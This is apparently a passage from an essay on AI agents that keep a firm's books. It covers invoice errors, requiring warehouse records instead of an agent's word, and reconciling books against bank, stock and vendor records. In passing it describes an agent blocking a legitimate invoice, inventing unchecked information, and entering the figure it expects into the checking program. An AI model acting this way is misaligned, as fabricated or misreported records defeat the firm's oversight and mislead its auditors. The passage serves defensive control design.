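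*Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don't Guarantee It* gives a similar example, in which an agent blocks a supplier's invoice as a duplicate when the supplier had resubmitted it for a partly fulfilled order. The essay argues that databases never needed to test whether a change was a good decision, because a person had always considered it first. This overstates how carefully people consider such changes, as Citigroup's three mistaken approvals on the Revlon loan show. The essay also observes that the agent's reasoning disappears once the transaction ends. A log that keeps the vendor's email partly solves this problem if an auditor reads it, because the email shows that the vendor had only made an offer.

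The firm can prevent this error by changing `apply_credit` to require a return record from the warehouse instead of a sentence from the agent. The agent could still invent any information that a procedure accepts from it without checking, such as the reason for cancelling a disputed bill.

### Reconciliation with the world

A firm can find some of these errors by regularly comparing its books with other parties' records or with the things the books represent. *Commercial Security* describes a firm's data as a model of part of the firm. The table shows three cases in which that model is wrong.

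| Compared with | In the books | Outside | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | $45,200 in cash | $40,400 | A second $4,800 payment that the books lack |
| Stock count | 40 chairs | No chairs | A false delivery record |
| Vendor's statement | $4,200 owed | $4,800 owed | A credit the vendor never gave |

To reconcile the books with the bank statement, a program matches each payment in the books with a line on the statement and lists whatever doesn't match. Some differences are only due to timing, since a transfer sent on the last day of the month may appear on the statement a day later. The program should keep these on its list until they clear, or someone could hide a missing payment by claiming it is still on its way.

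A difference shows that something is wrong but usually not what caused it. If the chairs are missing, for example, the log shows who recorded the delivery and from which document. The firm then corrects the books with a new entry and checks them again.

How often to check depends on how much work the check takes and how much damage an error can do before the next check. A program can compare the cash account with the bank's records every night, but counting furniture takes people's time and may be worth doing only a few times a year. If the agent pays 40 bills a week and the bank comparison is monthly, more than 150 payments could go out between the first error and the next comparison.

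Even careful reconciliation can miss some errors. If the firm owes invoices 203 and 230, and the agent pays 230 instead of 203, the books will still agree with the bank statement. They will also agree with the vendor's statement, because both will show invoice 203 as unpaid. The outside record also has to reach the checking program without passing through the agent. If the agent copies the bank balance into the program, it can enter the figure it expects instead of the one on the statement.
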